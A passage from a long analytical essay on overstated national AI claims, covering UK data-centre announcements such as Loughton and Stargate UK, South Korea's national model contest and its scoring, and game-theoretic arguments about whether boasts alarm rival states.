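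The queue for connections also contains speculative projects that may never go ahead, so a place in it is weak evidence that a data centre will be built. In July 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, proposed a large upfront fee and strict deadlines to drive out speculative data-centre projects. Slaughter and May expects the plan to become an "outright cull" (*Pay to Stay*, 2026).

### What a headline sum contains

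On 13 January 2025 Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, launched a national AI plan. The UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) said that three technology firms had committed £14 billion and 13,250 jobs. Vantage Data Centres accounted for more than £12 billion and Nscale for $2.5 billion, or about £2 billion. Kyndryl promised up to 1,000 jobs and no stated sum. The summary used the word "committed", but further down the page Vantage only "plans to invest", so most of the headline figure rested on one developer's intentions.

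An announced investment can also combine very different kinds of spending. Suppose a company announces a £1 billion investment in a country's AI, made up of £700 million for imported chips, £200 million for ten years' rent in an existing data centre, and £100 million for new cabling, cooling and staff. It then rents the chips to an American AI developer. The announcement is accurate, but the country gets no new building, and its own researchers get no extra computing unless they outbid the American developer. A minister who said that national AI capacity had grown by £1 billion would be overstating the increase.

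The British announcements have all of these features. Nscale, BT and Nvidia plan to put up to 14 megawatts of "sovereign" capacity in three existing BT sites, which is a quick and sensible way to add chips but creates no new sites. Two American companies, Microsoft and OpenAI, were to be the main users of Nscale's two best-known British projects. In March 2026 the Guardian argued that some of the promised facilities might not be new investments and called them "phantom investments", according to Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026).

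One project can also appear in more than one total. Nscale's data centre at Loughton in Essex was part of the January 2025 announcement. That September, Microsoft said it would spend part of its $30 billion investment in Britain on a supercomputer at the same site, according to the BBC's *What is the new AI supercomputer planned for Essex?* The two announcements cannot be added together accurately, because the published figures do not separate the cost of the building from the cost of the chips.

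### The scaffolding yard at Loughton

In the January release, the government said that Nscale had "signed a contract to build the largest UK sovereign AI data centre" at Loughton by 2026. Nscale later planned to install 23,040 Nvidia chips there, with a 50-megawatt power supply that could grow to 90 megawatts. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) calculates that 90 megawatts, used continuously, would match the electricity use of about 315,000 British homes.

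Microsoft agreed to use computing power at the site in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. Nscale said it had confirmed its investment by buying the land, and that the supercomputer would be "live" by the last quarter of 2026. The BBC reported that work on the data centre was "ongoing".

When Guardian reporter Aisha Down visited in February 2026, the site was a working scaffolding yard with no sign of construction. Land records from the time of the September announcement still listed a different company as the owner, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026). Registration can lag behind a sale, so the records alone do not show that Nscale had not bought the land.

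The Guardian also reported that no contract existed for the £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) investment. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged this and said it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". It nevertheless rejected the charge of phantom investments, saying that the AI sector had attracted more than £100 billion of private investment since the government took office and had grown 23 times faster than the wider economy the year before. Those figures do not address Loughton, and the department is in a poor position to vouch for a total that appears to consist largely of commitments it does not audit.

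Press accounts of the missing contract treat two statements in the January release as one. Officials wrote that Nscale had *announced* the $2.5 billion, which is a pledge, and had *signed a contract* to build at Loughton, which is a claim of fact. The department's admission concerns the money, so Nscale might still have had an agreement about Loughton with a landowner or a builder. In March 2026, fourteen months after the release, a member of parliament asked whether anyone had signed a formal contract with Nscale for the construction. The junior minister Kanishka Narayan would not confirm that a contract existed, replying that such matters "are for the lead private sector investor to confirm", as Parallel Parliament's *Nscale* (2026) records.

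The Adam Smith Institute's *We'd suggest changing the planning system, Matey* is more forgiving, treating an empty site after a year as unremarkable in a country that builds so slowly. The institute, a free-market think tank in London, compared Loughton with the Lower Thames Crossing, a road tunnel approved in 2025 after a 16-year planning process costing more than £1.2 billion. The comparison fits Loughton only in part, because the scheme already had outline planning approval in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre*. In early 2026 the town council was still asking for proof that the site would not strain the local grid or raise bills. By then Nscale had moved the opening to early 2027 because it wanted the newest Nvidia processors, according to Eastern Eye's *Microsoft backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands*.

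Electricity turned out to be the bigger obstacle. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that Nscale had full planning permission and a 90-megawatt connection agreement, but had learned that the power would not arrive in time for the opening. The company began looking for its own supply and talked to Bloom Energy, a Californian maker of natural gas fuel cells, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*. By the autumn the expected date for grid power had slipped to the 2030s.

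In October 2026 Microsoft pulled out of Loughton. A spokesperson said the decision concerned a single site and that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with Nscale (Williams, 2026, *Data center, Microsoft abandons the Nscale project*). Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said it still wanted to build at Loughton, while also looking at other British locations. The site has planning permission but no main customer, no computing capacity, and no date for power before the next decade.

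### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and Nscale on 16 September 2025, during preparations for the same state visit. The companies planned to run OpenAI's models on chips in Britain for public services, banks and other users who need their data to stay in the country. One of the sites was Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, in a new "AI Growth Zone". The government promises faster planning and better access to the grid in these zones.

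OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would "explore offtake up to 8,000 GPUs" in early 2026, with the potential for 31,000 later. Offtake is an agreement to buy what a facility produces, so OpenAI had committed only to considering renting the chips. Later coverage often described this as a promise to deploy them.

OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026, just after the quarter in which it had planned to start. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes its statement that it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Industrial electricity cost roughly four times as much in Britain as in the United States, and the rules on AI and copyright were unsettled, but both problems already existed in September 2025. Bloomberg adds that OpenAI was reining in its spending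 before a stock market listing, which gave it a reason to pause whatever Britain did.

In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site for the project before announcing it. Nobody had applied for planning permission at Cobalt Park. OpenAI had worded its announcement cautiously enough that none of this contradicted it. The government was less careful, and included the project in a £31 billion package that it presented as proof of Britain's competitiveness in AI.

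### Megawatts announced and megawatts running

Loughton's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much power a given number of chips needs. Its 23,040 chips and 50 megawatts work out at about 2.2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. Computer Weekly reports 12,600 chips and about 20 megawatts at a Portuguese site, or about 1.6 kilowatts per chip. At those rates, Stargate UK's first 8,000 chips would have needed about 13 to 17 megawatts, and all 31,000 about 49 to 67. The modest BT project, at 14 megawatts, is therefore about the size of Stargate UK's first stage.

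*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes a $919 billion South Korean programme, announced in July 2026, to build 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029 and 18.4 by 2035. The 2035 total is more than seven times the current capacity of all Britain's data centres. The budget is at least consistent with the planned capacity, since it comes to about $50 billion per gigawatt, and Loughton's £2 billion ($2.7 billion) for 50 megawatts comes to $54 billion per gigawatt.

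Kan and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, think the Korean timetable is aggressive but achievable, because regulation is favourable and President Lee Jae-myung has made the programme a personal legacy. They have identified three active sites with a planned total of 4.4 gigawatts, just over half of the first phase. They also expect much of the capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI, so a Korean minister who called all 18.4 gigawatts "sovereign AI" would be stretching even the softer meaning of "sovereign". The government's own contest for a national model has a budget of about $350 million, less than a two-thousandth of the headline sum.

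Stargate's site at Abilene, Texas, progressed faster after its announcement than the one at Loughton. Trump presented Stargate at the White House in January 2025, eight days after Starmer's launch. By that autumn two of Abilene's eight data centres were running, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more*. The comparison slightly overstates Abilene's speed, because builders had started there in 2024, whereas Loughton had neither builders nor a firm supply of power.

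| Project | Announced | Running at the latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Loughton | 50 MW by 2026, later up to 90 MW | None (October 2026) |
| Stargate UK | 8,000 chips, roughly 13–17 MW, in early 2026 | None; OpenAI paused it in April 2026 |
| Nscale's main Norwegian site | 30 MW | 6.4 MW (October 2026) |
| South Korea | 8,400 MW by 2029; 18,400 MW by 2035 | No published total; 4,400 MW planned at active sites |
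| Abilene, Texas | 1,200 MW | Two of eight data centres, about 300 MW if all are the same size (autumn 2025) |

Announcements about chips can come apart even sooner, as when Malaysia retracted one about Huawei AI servers in 2025.

### Overstatement or ordinary delay

Loughton's missed opening date proves little by itself, since more than a quarter of data-centre capacity was delayed in 2025, by one estimate that The Next Web cites. The original date was optimistic, though. A conventional build takes 24 to 36 months, so even if work had started in January 2025, the site would have opened between January 2027 and January 2028, not in 2026. But Nscale had bought a maker of prefabricated units, and using those made the 2026 date possible on paper. Nothing in the public record suggests that ministers knew in January 2025 about the wait for power. On timing, Loughton is best judged an ordinary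 delay after an over-optimistic forecast.

The statement that Nscale had signed a contract is different, because it was either true or false on the day. It is unsupported so far, and Nscale's own account makes it harder to believe. In September 2025 the company said it had confirmed its investment by buying the site, eight months after it had supposedly signed a contract to build there, although developers do sign conditional agreements for land they do not yet own. The £14 billion is the clearest overstatement of the three, because officials called the money committed when most of it was still a company's plan.

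Starmer had left office by the time Microsoft withdrew, so the collapse of what he had called the country's largest sovereign AI data centre did him little harm. Announcements that make clear what stage a project has reached are less likely to cause embarrassment later. In *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (June 2026), EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, reported that construction had begun on a national machine that will cost the public up to £750 million, and that the site should be finished in autumn 2027. Even so, EPCC called the unbuilt machine "the UK's most powerful computer".

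In April 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, working with the Manchester Mill, investigated a data centre that a private firm, Media Stream AI, had launched in Salford as sovereign AI. TBIJ (2026) found an empty retail unit, and Salford council had never received a relevant planning application, so delay cannot explain the data centre's absence. The company, not the government, made the claim, although the backbench MP Afzal Khan had attended the launch.

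## How often official claims outrun results

The public learned of the empty retail unit in Salford because reporters went to look at it. If they had found a working data centre with the promised number of chips, they would have had no story. Because the press tends to report failures in national AI rather than successes, even a long list of exposed claims cannot show how often governments overstate what they have.

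### Why scandals do not add up to a rate

Suppose governments make N capability claims in a year. Let r be the share that are overstatements, and e the chance that someone exposes an overstatement. The number of exposed cases, X, is then roughly

X = N × r × e.

A newspaper archive records only the overstatements that outsiders caught, and the same count can fit very different rates of overstatement. Suppose an archive holds 10 cases. If governments made 100 claims and outsiders caught half of the overstatements, 20% of the claims were overstated. If governments made 1,000 claims and outsiders caught a tenth of the overstatements, the share was 10%. If governments made 100 claims and outsiders caught a tenth of the overstatements, the share was 100%.

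The chance of exposure also differs between countries. Suppose two countries each overstate 20 of their 100 claims. The first publishes its models and has a free press, so outsiders catch 80%, or 16. The second keeps its models closed, and outsiders catch 10%, or two. A count of scandals would make the first country look eight times as bad. The teams behind K2 Think and Germany's Soofi S were in the first country's position.

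Claims about closed systems add to N but almost never to X, because no outsider can prove them right or wrong. If nobody disputes such a claim, that is not evidence in its favour.

### What the project indexes record

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a list from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, could be a starting point for counting how often official claims outrun results. Dated 20 April, it covers government-backed projects outside the United States and China since December 2022. To be included, a project needs an official document, such as a law or a contract, and a material contribution, such as public money or land. If a project's budget has been disclosed, the state's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data.

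The index classifies each project as announced, in procurement, in development or operational. For models, it records whether the developers trained from scratch and, if they didn't, names the base model if they have disclosed it. The researchers use outside lists, including the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers and Epoch AI's data, to corroborate claims about compute.

The CNAS index does not record whether an official's claim turned out to be true. Two of its rules, which make sense for a list of projects, would also skew a count of claims. It leaves out verbal endorsements and press releases about "strategic partnerships", which probably contain some of the loosest claims. It also counts a project as operational once its services are "at least partially available", so a government-backed site running a fifth of its planned capacity, like Nscale's in Norway, would qualify. CNAS plans to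 update the index every quarter, so a reader could compare editions to work out what share of the projects announced by April 2026 were running two years later. That would give a rate for projects, though not for claims.

The research firm Counterpoint ranks sovereign language models, and *Middle East Leads Sovereign AI LLM Race in H1 2026* (Einstein, 2026) ranked the Emirati model Falcon H1 first. Officials can use a result like that to make new claims about national AI capability, but the ranking does not establish whether anyone has overstated Falcon's abilities.

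### How to count claims

A proper count would start with the claims and check the outcomes later. Researchers would choose a source and a period in advance, such as every press release from a country's AI ministry in 2025, and list every capability claim, including the dull ones. Working from a fixed set of documents removes the bias towards claims that became scandals.

They would then code each claim as one about performance, rank, origin or hardware. Many sentences contain more than one claim, and each claim needs its own line. For example, Rakuten's phrase "Japan's largest high-performance AI model" contains claims about size, quality and, through the word "Japan's", origin. Targets and forecasts need a separate list.

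Next, the researchers would set the date of the evidence. For a claim about the present, they would use the day the official made the claim. For a forecast, they would also use the day the promised result was due, and score the two dates separately.

Finally, two people working separately would score each claim as met, unmet or untestable. Untestable claims have to stay in the total. Suppose that of 100 claims, 50 are met, 20 are unmet and 30 are untestable. The share of unfounded claims is then between 20%, if all the untestable ones are true, and 50%, if none are. Leaving them out would give 20 out of 70, or 29%, which looks more precise but assumes that officials are as honest about closed systems as about open ones. Evidence from growth statistics suggests they are not.

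Applied to nine claims, the scheme gives these results.

| Claim | Kind | Score | Who exposed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think beats models 20 times its size (UAE, September 2025) | Performance | Unmet | ETH Zurich's SRI Lab | Soon after launch |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 is Japan's largest high-performance model (March 2026) | Origin | Met, if a model built on a Chinese one counts as Japanese | Outsiders who read the configuration file | A day |
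| Rio 3.5 is the city's further training of Qwen (Brazil, June 2026) | Origin | Unmet | Nex-AGI | Soon after release |
| A robot dog is an example of India's own technology (February 2026) | Origin | Unmet | Viewers | Almost at once |
| India is "clearly in the first group" (January 2026) | Rank | Untestable, since no index defines the groups | Nobody | – |
| South Korea is one of the three leading AI powers (August 2026) | Rank | Untestable, since the speaker named no index | Nobody | – |
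| Nscale has signed a contract to build at Loughton (UK, January 2025) | Hardware | Untestable so far | The Guardian raised the doubt | 13 months |
| Malaysia's Huawei AI servers (2025) | Hardware | Untestable | The government retracted it | Days |
| South Korean models will reach 95% of the leaders' performance (June 2025) | Performance target | Unmet as of August 2026 | The science ministry | 14 months |

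Four of the nine claims in the table are unmet, but 44% is not an estimate of how often official claims outrun results, because most of these claims were included after somebody had already challenged them. South Korea's 95% was a target, so missing it does not make it an overstatement.

The last column fits the earlier prediction that overstatements about open models are exposed quickly, while those about buildings can last a year or more. Even this is weak evidence, because the table omits overstatements that nobody has noticed yet, which take the longest to come to light.

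### South Korea's 95%

South Korea's contest for a national model is easier to assess than the other cases because the government set a numerical target in advance and asked an outside company to measure performance. When the government launched the project in June 2025, it aimed for a language model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

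A percentage of another model's performance has no definite meaning until a test is chosen. On an old exam benchmark where the best models score 92, a national model needs only 87.4 to reach 95% of their performance, and many ordinary models could do that. The science ministry chose a harder measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. 서 (2026) explained in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두*, on the Korean news site iNews24, that the version in use combined nine tests, including banking tasks, programming, physics and long documents.

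Artificial Analysis published the scores of the four remaining entrants on 13 August 2026. Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies, scored 47. Upstage, another start-up, scored 37, and SK Telecom scored 35. LG AI Research, which had won the first round in January, scored 31. The world's leading model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, scored 63. Motif reached about 75% of the leader's score and LG about 49%.

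At its briefing on 18 August, the ministry said that meeting the goal would have taken more than 57 points, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match*. That is 95% of 60, whereas 95% of 63 is almost 60, so the ministry may have used a slightly weaker model as its reference. Motif missed the lower threshold by ten points, so it would have fallen short of either one.

The ministry could have chosen a test more favorable to Korean models. It also ran a benchmark from a state agency, the National Information Society Agency (NIA), worth 15 points in the contest. Entrants averaged 13.05 points, and SK Telecom got 13.4. If the agency converted scores to points proportionally, SK Telecom scored at least 89% as high as the world's best model would have, because no model could get more than 15 points. If that model had got 14.1 or less, an official could have announced that a Korean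 model had met the 95% target.

### Why the best entrant went out

The ministry dropped Motif from the contest on the same day. The scoring kept the first round's split between benchmarks, experts and users. The detailed figures below come from the ministry's explanation two days later, reported in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026). Motif's own results come from *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han, 2026).

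| Part | Points available | Best score | Average of four | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 (Motif) | 9.48 | 11.9 |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 13.05 | about 12.7 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 29.5 (LG) | 28.75 | 27.1 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | 10.53 | 14.1 for both groups of users |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.6 (LG) | 7.03 | (included above) |
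| Total | 100 | – | about 68.8 | 65.8 |

Each point on the index was worth a quarter of a point in the contest, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index became a four-point lead in the contest. Motif finished about two points above the average on benchmarks overall, but more than one and a half points below it with the experts and three and a half below it with the users.

In *National AI Team Fails at 'Point Allocation Design'*, Kim (2026) blames the 60 points that depended on people's ratings and asks what the project is for. Kan and colleagues, who consider Motif 3 the best open model from outside China, add that nobody outside the evaluation knows which tasks the users tried or what they looked for. The users also knew whose model they were testing, which could favour famous companies. Some of the experts' criteria, such as "ecosystem impact", suit a conglomerate better than a company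 with fewer than 30 employees that spent about $15 million on computing for its model.

The complaint about opacity is strong, but the one about favouring big companies is weaker, because Upstage is also a start-up and it advanced without the top score in any of the five parts. The ministry praised Upstage's model for its integration with the web portal Daum and for running on chips from FuriosaAI, a Korean firm.

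Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif's technology was outstanding but that it did less well on usability and applicability. After the first round, the ministry had raised the points for practical use within the expert review from 10 to 15. It says the change served the project's purpose, and that it set the criteria in consultation with all four teams, who did not object (Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*). This answers any complaint that the rules changed late, but it does not answer Kan and colleagues, because a team can agree that usability should count without knowing how the judges will measure it.

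Motif appealed and asked for its detailed scores. It attached a six-page statement and received a one-word answer, "Dismissed", according to Kim's *Despite Issuing a 6-Page Statement* (2026). The ministry said officials would explain the decision in person.

A separate dispute concerned "benchmaxxing", training a model to do well on a particular test. In July, the American data company AfterQuery had reportedly offered the entrants data and methods that would raise their scores. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and it found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Critics in the industry replied that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers and cannot tell how the developers trained it (서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*). Ryu said that the issue had not affected the result, so it cannot justify dropping Motif.

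Three companies that survived the round now want benchmarks to count for less, but all of them trailed Motif on the index. Independent academics offered more useful suggestions. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) quotes Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University. Lee wants the judges to measure usability with reproducible figures, such as response time and running cost. He would also cap the weight of foreign indexes, because otherwise state money would go into optimising models for a foreign leaderboard.

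Questions about the judges reached parliament in October. 최 (2026) reported in *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여* that five of the eight assessors who had chosen Motif as a replacement contestant had also judged earlier stages. The head of the agency that runs the contest promised to review repeat appointments. The overlap is weak evidence about the August decision, since those assessors had let Motif into the contest.

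### "One of the world's three leading AI powers"

At the August briefing, Ryu spoke as if South Korea had already reached its goal of becoming one of the top three AI powers. Ryu said the gap between the Korean models and the world's best had narrowed since the first round, "further strengthening Korea's position as one of the world's three leading AI powers" (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). At the same briefing, the ministry reported that its other target was out of reach.

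Ryu had some support for the claim. The ministry said Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from outside the United States and China. If countries are ranked by their best model, South Korea was third, but it was fourth on Stanford's broader index.

But the ministry had just eliminated the model that supported its claim. The best remaining entrant, Upstage, scored 37 points. In June its chief executive had compared an unfinished version's score of more than 40 with 39 for France's Mistral and 37 for Canada's Cohere, and had set a goal of more than 50 by the summer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?* The index may have changed between June and August, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, the three models the state still supports do not put South Korea clearly ahead of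 France or Canada.

### The final round and a bigger budget

LG, SK Telecom and Upstage are now in the third round. Each has about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, which cost the state roughly 40 billion won per team to rent for six months. Nam (2026) expected the ministry to choose two finalists by the end of 2026 (*Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*), but the ministry has since confirmed February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Officials have been working out the criteria with the three teams and plan to adjust them as the technology changes. According to The Korea Herald (2026), the first services built on domestic models will open to users on 15 December.

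The ministry has lowered its goal for the contest. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in October that the aim was to bring the models closer to the open-weight models used worldwide. A second programme, due to start in March 2027, will pursue the higher goal with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, about ten times the contest's budget. Most of the money will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. When asked whether this goal was too ambitious, Ryu said that competing on equal terms with the American giants was unrealistic and that the aim was a model comparable to China's best (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

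### Why the ministry published its own shortfall

The ministry could hardly have hidden the scores, because all four teams had released their models in July and Artificial Analysis had posted the results five days before the briefing. In the earlier model's terms, the chance of exposure was close to 1, and a minister who claimed success would have been refuted within hours.

That explains why officials did not inflate the scores, but not why they told reporters that the goal required more than 57 points, which few people would have worked out for themselves. They most likely did so to get more funding. At the same briefing, Ryu said there was a consensus on changing how the state supports such models, and by 8 September the ministry had a plan to invest 4.7 trillion won, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). Trailing the leader by 16 points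 gave officials a good argument for a budget ten times larger.

Officials say instead that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, changed the competition, and that the companies themselves told them that spreading chips across several teams could not close the gap. They may well be sincere, and their account fits the same sequence of announcements. They are also blaming events abroad. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon objected that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began, and that the country lacked a strategy.

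The ministry was less open about figures that did not help its case. On 18 August it withheld the individual teams' scores, and Ryu argued that publishing them could unintentionally harm a company (안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). Two days later, after complaints about transparency, it released the top score in each part. The concern was reasonable, since a low official score could hurt a start-up looking for investors. But the ministry had already announced that Motif was the weakest of the four, and the scores might have helped Motif explain why to investors.

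## The argument that overstated claims alarm rivals

South Korea's science ministry reported its shortfall to a Korean audience, but foreign governments could read the figures as easily as Korean voters could. They can read boasts too. A common worry about overstated claims is that rivals take them seriously and respond by spending more, cutting corners or restricting trade, so that a search for applause at home feeds an arms race. The argument has five premises:

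1. A rival government notices a claim made for listeners at home.
2. It believes the claim, or cannot safely ignore it.
3. It reads the claim as a threat.
4. It builds up its own AI in response, or imposes controls such as limits on chip exports.
5. It would not have done so anyway.

The argument works only if all five hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five held would be about 17%. Even at 90% each, it would be about 59%.

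### Does the rival notice?

Governments make far more claims than any rival can follow, and Rio de Janeiro's merged model probably worried nobody in Washington. But governments pay people to read the speeches of their serious rivals, and boastful governments often translate their own. Russia's state news agency, for example, published an English version of Putin's claim that three countries have sovereign AI.

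Claims meant for the public are hard to keep from rivals. Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) studies this problem in companies. A laboratory that warns the public about a dangerous capability also tells its competitors that it may be ahead. Ding's example is Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding adds that public records cannot show whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's plans.

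A rival that pays close attention also sees the more modest claims. For example, an analyst who reads Putin's remark can also read Sberbank's humbler sales pitch to foreign buyers.

### Why a boast is weak evidence

A government would learn little about a rival's real strength by asking. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains that both states would gain from avoiding a damaging miscalculation, but each also wants a good bargain, and exaggerating its strength may deter a challenge or win a concession. Game Theory 101's *How does incomplete information cause war?* concludes that weak states always want to bluff, so talk can't communicate anything meaningful.

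Costly signals carry more information. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. A leader can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which takes money whatever happens next, or tie their own hands by making a commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either signal, although he admits it is a puzzle why this does not hold in every real case. Slantchev argues that military moves sink costs and tie hands at the same time.

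In Fearon's terms, a boast about AI usually neither sinks costs nor ties a government's hands. It costs almost nothing to make, and voters rarely get the chance to punish it when exposure at home is unlikely. Fearon's signals also concern what a state is willing to do rather than what it can do. A government that buys 10,000 chips has spent a lot of money, but it has shown only that it wants strong AI. A better signal of technical ability is something others can test, such as K2 Think's published weights.

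Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how little a cheap boast should change a rival's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival sees a 10% chance that another state has a dangerous AI capability. If 90% of states with the capability would boast of it, and 60% of states without it would do the same, then

P(capable | boast) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%.

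The boast raises the rival's estimate by four points. If only 10% of incapable states boasted, the second term in the denominator would fall to 0.09 and the estimate would rise to 50%. The same boast is therefore much more alarming from a state that rarely exaggerates.

A boast could even reassure rivals. In Ding's model, the laboratories with the most valuable leads keep quiet most often, because they lose the most if a competitor tries to catch up. If states behaved the same way, with 50% of strong states boasting and 60% of weak ones, a boast would lower a rival's estimate of the chance that the state is strong from 10% to about 8.5%.

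### When a weak boast is enough

A rival does not have to believe a claim to act on it. Suppose that it loses 10 if the capability is real and it has not prepared, and that preparing costs 1.2 whether or not the capability is real. Preparing is worthwhile when

10 × P(capable) > 1.2,

or when the probability is above 12%. Before the boast the expected loss is 1.0, so the rival does nothing. After it, the expected loss is 1.43, so the rival prepares. It does so knowing that six in every seven such boasts are empty, and it is still making the right choice.

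But a boast this weak prompts a rival to prepare only if the rival was already close to doing so, with an earlier estimate between about 8.3% and 12%. A rival below that range still does nothing, and one above it was preparing before the boast. The more informative boast, which only a tenth of incapable states would make, prompts any rival that started between 1.5% and 12% to prepare.

Higher stakes do not rescue the argument. If the loss from being unprepared were 100 instead of 10, the threshold for preparing would fall to 1.2%, and a rival with a 10% estimate would have prepared long ago. If the stakes are so high that a rival "cannot safely ignore" a boast, it would probably have acted without one. The best reply is that governments also decide how much to prepare, so a rise in the estimate from 10% to 14% might slightly increase an existing budget.

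### When a claim looks like a threat

In international relations, the idea that defensive steps can frighten others is called the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how many of the things a state does to make itself safer leave other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but a navy that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, so it threatened other countries whatever the British intended.

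AI can also serve both defence and attack, since a model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. But much of what governments claim about national AI hardly seems threatening, such as a chatbot that speaks ten Indian languages. A state may even welcome an ally's progress. Jervis notes that after Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed.

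How threatening a claim seems therefore depends heavily on who makes it. According to Jervis, a state predisposed to see another as an adversary reacts faster and more strongly to the other's actions, and a vulnerable state cannot safely wait for clear evidence. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not. An Emirati claim to a world-leading reasoning model probably alarms no one in London, but a similar claim from Beijing could alarm Washington. The premise that such claims alarm rivals is fairly strong for China and the United States and weak for most other pairs of countries.

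An official who overstates a country's AI capabilities may not understand why rivals are alarmed. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. People who think this way take any objection as proof of hostile intent. A minister who exaggerated only to please voters could likewise take a rival's export controls as proof of hostility and call for countermeasures.

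Jervis also describes the opposite error. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. A government that dismissed every foreign claim as meant only for a domestic audience would risk a similar mistake.

### Build up, wait or give up

Soviet leaders hoped that their missile boasts of the 1950s would make the United States back down, and in theory that can happen. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes earlier research in which firms in a patent race reveal their progress to signal strength or to make cautious competitors quit. In Ding's model, news of the leader's progress makes a competitor speed up only if it can still catch up, and discourages it if the lead is insurmountable.

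A boast is therefore most provocative when it makes a state look slightly ahead or close behind. Many official claims do this, since "among the best in the world" and "six months behind" both suggest that the contest is still open. There is also some evidence that competitors act on rumours. Ding cites OpenAI's own report that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing of a possible breakthrough elsewhere.

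*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the fear of losing more directly. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that appetite for risk only partly explained unsafe choices, which could also result from players' early habits, their opponents' behaviour and their fear of falling behind. The players were individuals in a game, without a government's analysts, budgets or months to think.

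Rivals' beliefs may be a poor guide to their behaviour. Ding finds that, up to a point, paying laboratories to issue warnings leads to more warnings and makes each one more likely to provoke a chase, yet a competitor who receives a warning estimates the sender's progress just as it would without the payments. A researcher who measured only competitors' beliefs would miss the extra racing.

### Is it safer to know a rival's strength?

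The best-known model of an AI race suggests that accurate information can make everyone less safe, even if false claims are also dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams, which could be companies or states, competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them can do better by changing only its own safety level.

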